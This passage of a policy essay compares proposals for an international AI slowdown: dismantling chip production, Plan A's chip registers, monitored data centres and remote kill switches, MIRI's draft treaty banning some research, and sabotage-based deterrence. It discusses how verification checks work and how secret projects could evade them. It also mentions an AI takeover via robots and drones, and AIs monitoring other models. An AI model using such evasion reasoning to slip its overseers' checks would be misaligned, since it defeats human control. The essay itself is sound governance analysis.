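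A stock of that size would be hard to rule out. It is less than 1 per cent of the January 2026 total, so governments could miss it even if they found 99 per cent of the world's chips. Epoch AI's public database covers an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute, at 86 sites, according to its *AI data centers*. Governments could find much more by demanding manufacturers' records, but they would need to find nearly all the chips.

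The commenter who proposed dismantling made several replies:

- **Motive.** Governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would probably not want to build superintelligence in secret.
- **Detection.** Spies would have a better than 70 per cent chance of finding the project, and other countries would then probably bomb it.
- **Wear.** AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and the project could not buy replacements.
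- **Visibility.** Even a very capable AI would probably need to build robots, chips and drones before it could take over, and this would be easy to notice in a world that had none.

The reply about motive is weak because, as another participant pointed out, each government could still gain power by cheating, however dangerous it thought AI was. Fear might lead both sides to agree on a stricter limit without making either more likely to keep to it. The detection estimate is a guess, and it leaves up to a 30 per cent chance that the project stays hidden. Relying on detection also means that a policy meant to spare the public from surveillance would depend on the threat of air strikes. Wear is a more serious problem for a project meant to last a decade, though the project could keep some chips switched off as spares.

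Plan A, the alternative, carries a similar risk. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that more and more companies and countries would acquire enough compute and software for a very rapid jump in capabilities. A single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week. After dismantling, far fewer groups could attempt such a project, and each would probably need years. But if one succeeded, governments would have no comparable AI of their own.

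## The case for tracked chips and monitored data centres

Plan A would let the chip industry keep growing, but the United States and China would each know where almost every AI chip is and could check what it is computing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the plan in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

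Tracking chips and monitoring data centres could let two governments that distrust each other keep to a limit on AI development, provided each can detect a breach in time to respond. The checks would apply to a small number of companies and industrial sites, and the public would keep the AI services it would lose if the supply chain were dismantled.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan, but argues that every alternative is worse. He said this in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026. He and his co-authors think there is a 5 to 20 per cent chance that anything like the plan will happen.

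### The rules and the timetable

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the rules that Plan A would impose:

1. Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
2. Buyers register too, and need permission to resell chips.
3. Data centres register and show inspectors that they are very secure against cyberattack.
4. Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
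5. The chips eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time.

The post compares these rules to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, accept inspections and secure their stock. It concedes that the drug rules cause a lot of paperwork and occasional shortages. The chip rules would be milder in one way, because pharmacies enter each patient's prescription in a state database, while Plan A has no equivalent record of who uses AI.

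Chips already in use would need a separate effort. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, officials would trace them through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The two governments would then move them to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. By the plan's own estimate, officials could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way.

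| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | The US Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI becomes a leading issue in the presidential election |
| About 2029 | The United States and China make a deal, halt development temporarily, and begin to locate and move chips |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in monitored data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
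| Mid-2030s | The ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts, and huge numbers of AIs work on making later systems safe |
| About 2040 | Once researchers are confident that AI is safe, development continues to superintelligence |

China has a motive to accept because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. Existing companies would still train the models and sell access to them, but the two governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Other countries could join in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

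The ceiling keeps rising partly because the authors doubt that any deal would last long. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of those authors, cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, or about 7 per cent a year if the risk were constant. Governments that spent the decade waiting could end up racing again, having gained little from the delay.

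The same author estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future if a ten-year version of Plan A is executed well, 50 per cent with ten years of harsh compute caps and no exception for safety research, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are personal estimates, but they explain why the authors want researchers to study increasingly capable AI during the slowdown rather than just wait.

### Why Plan A would publish AI research

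Under a proposal called total research transparency, AI companies would publish their training code and algorithms but keep customers' data and model weights (a model's trained parameters) secret. Kokotajlo argues that this would help outside scientists spot unsafe methods and let the public see what values a company puts into its AI. It would also remove the need for a global regulator, since each country could regulate its own companies while other countries checked.

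The drawback is that a secret project could read the research too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares three policies by how much each would help such a project and how much everyone else would learn.

| Policy | Share of AI progress that a secret project could use | Share of safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish almost all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
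| Isolated auditors see the code and release agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors send out little more than a yes or no | 7% | 0% |

The percentages are rough guesses, but the trade-off is real. The proposal is to adopt the first policy and try to limit the damage by making most progress come from additional chips, which guards can protect, instead of better algorithms. More compute would also allow safer but less efficient methods. For example, the two countries could ban AI systems that reason in a form people can't read, and use extra compute to reach the same capability without them.

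Slowing algorithmic progress would take a capable regulator, and a commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario doubts that governments have one. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its AI subtly smarter. The American regulator has only 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time they raise the matter with India, companies in Europe and America have copied the technique, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight. Publishing new methods would weaken the incentive to invent them, since competitors could copy them, but one of the plan's authors has reportedly conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

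Publishing research also does badly on the fourth test of invasiveness, which is whether a later government can undo the measure. A government can end inspections, but it cannot withdraw an algorithm that has already been published.

### What each kind of check reveals

Inspectors would have to verify that registered chips are being used as their owners declare, and that nobody has a large stock of unregistered chips. No single method can do both, so most proposals combine several.

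| Check | What an inspector learns | What stays private | Does the technology exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who bought each chip and where it should be | What the chip computes | Yes, but the United States and China have no shared register |
| Site inspection | How many chips are present and whether any leave | Code, models and customers' data | Yes |
| Power and network signs | How large a site is, and whether its chips exchange enough data for a large training run | The content of the work | Partly; network limits need minor changes to existing equipment |
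| Proof of what code ran | Whether the chips did the work that the owner declared | Code and data, if the checking system is secure | Partly; it is not yet secure enough for use between rival states |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether a chip keeps to agreed rules | Almost everything else | No; designs exist but need development |

### Chip records and site inspections

The first two checks rely on paperwork, counting and cameras. In January 2026, as part of a policy for selling certain chips to China, the Trump administration began requiring chip makers to verify their customers' identities, certify the physical security of the places where the chips would go, and have an outside laboratory confirm the chips' performance. These rules partly overlap with Plan A's register.

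Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend focusing on chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would start from a known stock, established either at the factories or through declarations confirmed on site, and then keep those chips under watch. They could begin immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing security cameras. They would not need to read any code, but the host country would have to let foreign inspectors into some of its most valuable industrial sites.

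Plan A's 98.5 per cent figure depends on access to confidential sales records and on cooperation from both governments. Public information would not be enough. In early 2025, Epoch AI's data on computing clusters covered less than 4 per cent of Google's own chips.

If the world has 35 million H100-equivalents of computing power, the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 525,000. A single secret project would probably have fewer. One of Plan A's authors estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of world compute, or about 175,000 H100-equivalents.

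However, finding 98.5 per cent of the world's chips would not mean finding 98.5 per cent of China's, as *Introducing Plan A* suggests. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of world compute at the end of 2025, so a project with 0.5 per cent of the world total would have almost a tenth as much as they did. Smuggled chips and growth in Chinese production might explain some of the gap, but American officials would still need a separate estimate for China before relying on the global figure.

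The job also gets harder as the industry grows. If the world's stock rose tenfold, inspectors would have to account for 99.85 per cent of it to keep the missing amount at 525,000.

Employees could reveal activity that records miss. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers so that staff can credibly confirm or contradict what their employers say about AI development. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well, and note strong precedents for both. Besides chips, a hidden project needs technicians and engineers, any of whom might disclose it.

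### Power and network signs

Heavy electricity use helps outsiders find a large data centre, but they can learn much less from it about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell training from other work by power consumption alone if a well-resourced government were trying to hide the training.

They consider limits on network connections more promising. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a model answering written questions only needs to send and receive text. A data centre could therefore put its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and slow connections outside it. The chips could still serve customers but would be inefficient for large training runs.

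An inspector could confirm the limit by examining cables and equipment, without seeing customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. The limit's main weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, so a limit that works today might need tightening later. Video services also need to move much more data than text services, so a tight limit would hamper some customers.

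### Proof of what code ran

Data centres that are allowed to train models need a different check. The operator would keep a register of every job its chips ran. Inspectors would pick some entries at random, re-run parts of those jobs on computers they trusted, and compare the results.

Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. Suppose that hiding a forbidden training run required 300 false entries, and inspectors re-ran a random 1 per cent of all entries. The chance of missing every false one would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. With 1,000 false entries, that chance would be less than 0.01 per cent.

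The harder problem is where to re-run the jobs. The American operator would not want to send its code to a Chinese computer, and Chinese inspectors would not believe results from an American one. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust to produce honest results without leaking secrets, but they call this "a tall order".

Two other methods could reduce the need for such a building. Some Nvidia chips already have a protected mode that can run only approved code and hide data from the machine's owner, though it may not withstand an attack by a state. Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that this could work for the largest training runs. They note that rules based on training compute currently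 rely on developers' own reports. But the proofs require a great deal of extra computation, so inspectors would probably use them on small samples.

Plan A's ceiling is supposed to limit capability, but even a perfect record of what code ran would not show how capable the resulting model was. Regulators would also have to test the models. Secure hardware could prove that they were testing the right one, but Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing capabilities is still at an early stage. The ceiling would be much harder to verify than a simple limit on compute. Publishing research would help, since outside experts could examine how a company had trained its model and challenge a misleading result.

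### Devices attached to chips

The most ambitious proposal, in *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), would automate much of this work by adding devices to AI chips that could verify compliance with an international agreement while protecting privacy. In the general design, a secure processor beside the AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. A sealed enclosure can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it.

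Such a device could report only that a chip was following the rules, without revealing the chip's code or data. It would do very well on the second test of invasiveness, what the watcher can see, provided both governments trusted it. But each would worry that the other had built in a hidden way to spy or cheat, so they would have to inspect the design and manufacturing together.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that verification doesn't have to wait for hardware that both sides trust. It also warns that the agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and compares this danger to the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The two sides would need to test the system thoroughly, learn what usually causes errors, and agree in advance how much extra information an operator must disclose at each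 stage of an investigation.

### Halting chips remotely

Plan A's fifth rule goes well beyond inspection, because it would let one government switch off another country's AI. Under Plan A, cryptographic software would ideally do this eventually. If it is not ready in time, the plan allows cruder kill switches or data centres that are easy to stop in some other way.

They want the switches because compute would keep growing during the deal. If the deal collapsed, companies could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, and Kokotajlo expects progress would then be much faster and more dangerous. The plan would destroy or disable chips added after the deal if either side abandoned it.

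Location would provide a second safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could easily defend its data centres, so each would destroy its own equipment before the other could seize it. Both would return to smaller, agreed stocks of chips that roughly preserved the earlier balance of power. The scenario presents this as a way to remove the chips without a war. A commenter doubted that investors would be enthusiastic about data centres in Mongolia under the threat of Chinese bombing.

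This is the least attractive part of the plan on the third test of invasiveness, which is who can order a halt. An American court can overturn an American regulator's order, but not one from officials in Beijing. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37, so a government that could halt its rival's AI could stop much of its rival's economy, perhaps during a dispute that had nothing to do with AI. The rival could retaliate in kind, which would deter casual use but make a real crisis more frightening.

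Two governments could agree to track chips and inspect data centres without giving each other the power to turn them off. They would have less protection against a sudden race if the deal failed, but many people might prefer that risk to giving another government that power.

### How long preparation would take

Plan A estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and other Oxford researchers, gives a longer estimate. It concludes that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps within "a few years". The work would involve installing specialised checking equipment in data centres and building at least one data centre that all parties had verified.

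The Oxford estimate uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, and that a treaty has to cover even secret military and intelligence work. Plan A's shorter estimate is more plausible under a regime that publishes most research, because inspectors would have fewer secrets to protect.

Harack and colleagues judge that states could already verify a joint project that pooled their resources. They could also share knowledge of AI risks or transfer chips, if the sender accepted the risk of misuse. But detailed rules for AI weapons would remain very hard to check even after five years, because armies don't want rivals examining their equipment. A treaty about data centres could therefore leave open how to verify limits on AI weapons.

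Scher and Thiergart, who are also cautious about the technology, found in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research, but that physical access could often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who are allowed to enter a building, count its chips and question its staff can start work before a perfect device exists. Governments with enough political will could start with crude methods and add ones that better protect privacy as they became available.

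In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Plan A still estimated that preparations would take one to two years. That time will not shrink until someone funds the work. Kokotajlo's median estimate in July was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A two-year programme beginning in December 2026 would finish at about the same time, and a five-year programme would finish three years too late. The Oxford estimate is therefore a reason to start now, but also to doubt that the most private forms of monitoring would be ready for the first emergency.

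The cost looks modest by comparison. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the checks would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

American regulators could also start with domestic rules. In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A*, an interview from August 2026, Kokotajlo regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. They would also be easier to verify, since a company can show its own government things it would never show a foreign one.

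### A year at one data centre

Once the deal has begun, a hypothetical data centre in Ohio with 100,000 H100 chips uses 80,000 to serve customers and 20,000 for research, the split Kokotajlo suggests as an early rule for AI companies. At $40,000 each, the chips cost $4 billion. Monitoring at 0.1 to 1 per cent of that would cost $4 million to $40 million.

In January, the operator registers the building and its chips. American and Chinese inspectors compare the serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, count the chips and install cameras at the exits. They also check that the chips serving customers have only slow connections to the outside. Guards search employees for storage devices when they enter or leave, because a stolen copy of a model could end up in a secret project.

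In March, an AI company rents the research chips to train a model. It publishes the size of the run, its code and its methods. The operator records each job, and inspectors re-run a random sample.

In June, one result does not match. The operator first hands over maintenance records, as the agreed procedure requires. The records do not explain the mismatch, so inspectors examine the machine and find a faulty chip. The operator replaces it, and both governments record that the old one was removed and destroyed.

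In September, the two governments raise the capability ceiling. The company asks to train a stronger model, and the American regulator reviews its safety evidence. Chinese experts read the published research and can object through their own government.

At the end of December, the inspectors add up the chip-hours. The 20,000 research chips could have run for about 175 million hours over the year, and the register accounts for all but one million. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, so the missing hours could have supplied at most 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about 0.4 per cent of Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP for a training run. This gap is small for one data centre, but inspectors must add it to the gaps at every other site.

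The regime monitors the operator's technicians, the AI company's researchers and the businesses that make and buy the chips. The researchers lose the most privacy, because rivals and foreign officials can read most of their professional work. A student training a small model on a laptop doesn't have to register with anyone, and neither does a patient who asks the company's chatbot about an illness. Under Plan A, the chatbot would not keep a record of that conversation.

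The patient's privacy is less certain by the mid-2030s. According to *Introducing Plan A*, AIs from other companies and countries would then watch everything the most capable models did and refer anything suspicious to human monitors. If that included answers to customers, a foreign company's AI could read the patient's questions even though nobody stored them. The governments could reduce this risk by running the monitoring AI inside the data centre and strictly limiting what it could send out, but they would still have to decide when a person may see a private conversation.

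## The case for a treaty that also restricts research

Plan A would have AI companies publish most of their research, whereas a rival proposal would make much of it illegal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that might last for decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers the race to superintelligence a threat to human survival.

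The main argument for restricting research is that chip limits weaken as algorithms improve, which could eventually lead governments to monitor home computers. Restricting the work of thousands of specialists now could spare everyone else surveillance later, but governments would have to police ideas as well as equipment.

### What the treaty would forbid and allow

The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acted only by consensus. Either could veto decisions by the technical body that set the detailed rules. Other powerful states could join the Council later, and the drafters want almost every country to sign.

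| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with over 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

These limits are low. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

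People could keep using existing models, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The technical body could exempt self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests from the training limits. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility, though they could still own them and use them remotely. A developer training a model on 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the level where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the level that is banned.

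The drafters accept that no government is ready to sign, so they outline a gradual start. The United States and China would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential annual reports and warn each other of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate the limits and test the checks, and only then bring the full treaty into force.

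The early steps could be useful even if the later ones never happened. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that steering AI development may be more feasible than restricting it. It also argues that joint safety research might succeed where other initiatives fail, and that governments could start by bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety.

### How the halt would end

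The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to carry out further development.

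These conditions leave a lot of room for argument. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when it would have achieved its purpose and should end. A council of experts could decide, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent losing control of the decision. Companies would also work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty set, whether or not AI had become safe. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits.

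A state could leave MIRI's treaty after giving 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters first. A government that had lost faith in the treaty would probably refuse. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because that is how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Members could then respond if an outsider started building one. The shorter period gives members less reason to cheat, but less time to react when another leaves.

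### Why the drafters would not rely on chip limits

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They give three reasons for doing it anyway:

1. **Steady progress.** They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.
2. **Sudden jumps.** The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Another such advance could make the treaty's limits too high almost overnight.
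3. **New approaches.** Researchers might find a way to build AI that needs far fewer chips than current methods do.

These are good reasons to doubt that a fixed chip limit could last for decades. They matter less for a halt of two or three years, especially if governments lowered the limit as algorithms improved.

The drafters want a long halt because they doubt that AI can soon make superintelligence safe, which Plan A relies on. Scher and colleagues argue that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, or may not be trying to, and call relying on these systems an irresponsible gamble. Someone who finds Plan A's approach reasonable has much less need for a research ban, and would lose a lot by accepting one.

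The treaty also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In 2025, the drafters judged that these models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgment is harder to defend now that AI systems do a growing share of AI research. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that once catastrophically dangerous models exist, governments would have to monitor what people do with them, even on small clusters. The treaty would therefore intrude more on the public the longer governments wait.

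### What researchers could no longer do

The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- ways to make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train models outside monitored facilities
- better methods of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify this work as either controlled, meaning it could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Scientists could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or modelling the climate. A hospital team could improve a program that reads scans, for example, but might need to ask for a ruling if its method also made general-purpose models cheaper to train.

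The number of people affected depends on how widely governments apply the rules. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. The main hardware companies employ around a million people, though only a few thousand may be crucial to chip research. The drafters suggest monitoring those companies rather than each employee. By the first test of invasiveness, the number of people the overseer must watch, the treaty is far less invasive than general surveillance but much more invasive than a register of chips.

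The draft does worse on punishment, the fifth test. Each country would set its own penalties, and the drafters think these may need to be severe. They suggest that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Prison after a fair trial might be reasonable for someone who knowingly ran such a project. It would be much harder to justify for a student who published a clever shortcut, yet the draft counts publishing and teaching prohibited research as assisting it.

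In an emergency, the head of the technical body could also change the definition of restricted research immediately, for up to 30 days, without waiting for the Executive Council's approval. A researcher could therefore have to stop a project the day after lawfully starting it. Governments could soften this by promising not to prosecute anyone for work done before the change.

### How inspectors would check

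One of the treaty's drafters later described 28 measures that governments could use to enforce the ban (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). The paper does not decide which research should be illegal. The main measures place very different burdens on researchers.

| Measure | Existing practice | Burden on researchers and publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and asylum for whistleblowers | The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects | Low |
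| Signed statements from several employees that no banned work is under way | American executives certify their companies' accounts | Low |
| Interviews | Chemical weapons inspectors may question a plant's staff | Moderate: researchers may have to discuss their work with foreign officials |
| Auditors based inside AI organisations | Inspectors have worked full time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 | Moderate, and limited to selected organisations |
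| AI review of code and experiment records | Companies scan their own code for faults | Moderate if people see only suspected breaches |
| Advance registration of research plans | Medical trials need approval | Moderate to high, depending on the delay |
| Searches of property and computers | Police need a warrant | High, but only for people under suspicion |
| Monitoring software on work devices | Many companies and secret government offices use it | High: it may record most of a person's working day |
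| Official review before publication | US law restricts nuclear weapons information and some patents | High: officials can suppress a finding |
| Lie detectors | The CIA and the National Security Agency test their staff | High, with unreliable results |

Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated checks the most promising way to monitor known organisations. This is encouraging because whistleblower programmes don't intrude on most researchers. Automated review could also protect secrets if the software reported only likely breaches, but both governments would have to trust it.

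Scher considers the most serious problem to be data centres that inspectors do not know about, particularly if AI systems can do the research without human experts. He expects criminal penalties to cut work on frontier AI to perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative, and the remaining work could still be harmful.

If AI systems do most of the research, inspectors could watch the systems instead of the people. That would raise fewer objections in an AI laboratory, but one version would also monitor the public, using software to scan everything customers typed into AI services, and the replies, for signs of banned research. Many AI companies already scan conversations for prohibited uses, but under a treaty, foreign inspectors would also need proof that the scanning covered every relevant service. Such scanning would bring the treaty much closer to general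 surveillance on the second test, what the watcher can see, even if people read only the flagged conversations.

Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower rewards carry little of that risk. Governments could start with whistleblower rewards, interviews and signed statements, and add device monitoring and publication review only if these failed.

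### How this compares with weapons research

Governments already restrict some dangerous science. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files. A 1951 law lets officials forbid inventors from publishing or using inventions that could threaten national security.

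These laws show that a democracy can limit publication and remain a democracy, but they do not settle whether such limits are constitutional. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

An AI research ban would also intrude further into ordinary science than secrecy about how to design a bomb, which very few people need to know. A cheaper way to train models could be useful to hospitals, universities and thousands of businesses. Cryptography is a closer comparison because it is also widely useful mathematics. The United States restricted its export as if it were a weapon until 1996, even though it had earlier failed to stop the RSA encryption method from spreading.

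Some precedents for restricting research were voluntary. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, which ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Governments could similarly pay AI researchers to move into safety or medicine, which would make the ban fairer and leave fewer people with a reason to break it.

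Carlsmith points out that the treaty banning biological weapons had no effective means of verification, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years despite it. He thinks a government could enforce an AI research ban fairly well within its own borders, since many countries already outlaw some chemical and biological weapons research. Confirming that a rival government was also enforcing the ban would be far harder.

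### Pressure on states outside the treaty

A halt by the United States and China could still fail if another country carried on. MIRI proposes a series of measures, starting with incentives and ending with force:

1. Members offer outsiders technical help and access to monitored computing clusters.
2. They refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out.
3. They block imports of those countries' AI services, and impose sanctions and visa bans.
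4. They forbid their own citizens and companies to support banned research abroad. A researcher who moves to another country to continue it risks arrest.
5. They sabotage a dangerous project with cyberattacks, or seize or destroy its hardware.

The first two measures are promising because outsiders would find it extremely hard to make advanced chips on their own, and the chips they already had would wear out. The fourth puts a heavy burden on individuals because it would still apply to them when they went abroad.

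Sanctions have a mixed record. MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond to dangerous weapons programmes, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel also acquired them outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues believe it could not survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence. An AI treaty that was only as successful as the nuclear one would therefore fail by their own standard.

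That is why their draft openly authorises force as a last resort. They cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Under the draft, an attacker would have to use proportionate force, explain its target publicly and stop once the threat was gone. It could not annex territory or try to change the target country's government.

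These safeguards have two large gaps. Members would promise not to retaliate against a lawful strike, but the country attacked might not be a member and so would not have made that promise. The Executive Council would review each strike, but because it acts only by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without waiting for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, they would disable its project, and no state would try because each would know this. The others might secretly disrupt a training run or, at the extreme, bomb a data centre.

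Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see into their data centres and build those centres far from cities.

This approach needs no world authority and no inspectors reading scientists' papers. Carlsmith considers its fit with existing rivalries a serious advantage, but thinks it is dangerously unstable because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Deterrence would also probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently.

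The proposal does badly on the third test, who can order a halt, because a foreign government would decide and no court could overrule it. The greater problem is that an American strike on China, or a Chinese strike on the United States, could start a war between nuclear powers, though a strike on a small country's data centre might stay limited. Each government might also feel pressure to strike before it was sure what the other was building. The treaty carries some of the same danger, but its inspections and procedures for settling disputes would give governments a chance to correct a mistake before anyone attacked.

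### Whether the United States and China would hold back

Neither country could safely force the other to comply, so the treaty would last only while both wanted it. In Carlsmith's two-country example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if a country wins the race, 60 per cent if its rival wins, and 10 per cent if neither rushes.

What a government should do also depends on how much it values winning. Suppose it gives a score of 100 to a world that it leads, 75 to a shared one, 50 to one led by its rival and 0 to extinction. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to get there first. Multiplying each score by the chance of survival gives these results:

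| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 67.5 | 20 |
| **Government rushes** | 50 | 35 |

Rushing scores higher here only if the rival rushes too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, rushing would score higher whatever the rival did. With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 46 per cent chance that its rival will too. Even imperfect inspections could give it that confidence.

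The result changes if a government is less worried about AI. Suppose it believed that rushing carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction and that mutual restraint would remove that risk. Rushing alone would score 90, and holding back only 75. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt, but this government would prefer restraint only if it valued a shared world more than 90 per cent as highly as one it led.

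Extreme hostility would also change the result. If a government thought a world led by its rival was as bad as extinction, it might score a shared world at only 50. With the original risks, holding back together would then score 45 and rushing alone 50, so the government would rush whatever its rival did. In this true prisoner's dilemma, both countries would still prefer mutual restraint (45) to a race (25), but they would need a treaty with real penalties to achieve it.

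Secret cheating is another problem, and it gets worse the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which both countries keep adding chips. At first, a rival six months behind would need 12 months of cheating to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later, it would need less than six, leaving the leader less time to respond. Both sides would then need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring would cost more than one of them gained from the pause.

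In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Growth in compute shortens the warning time, so MIRI's treaty could last longer because its Executive Council could slow that growth by limiting chip production.

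A treaty that covered only chips would not stop governments from racing to improve algorithms. Carlsmith warns that if neither government can confirm that the other has stopped research, each may expect a secret programme and start its own, even while both obey the chip limits. They might then trust each other less, leave the agreement early or never sign it. If the treaty also banned research, each government would need convincing evidence that the other had stopped, and Scher remains unsure how easily any set of checks could provide it.

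## The case for voluntary restraint and ordinary regulation

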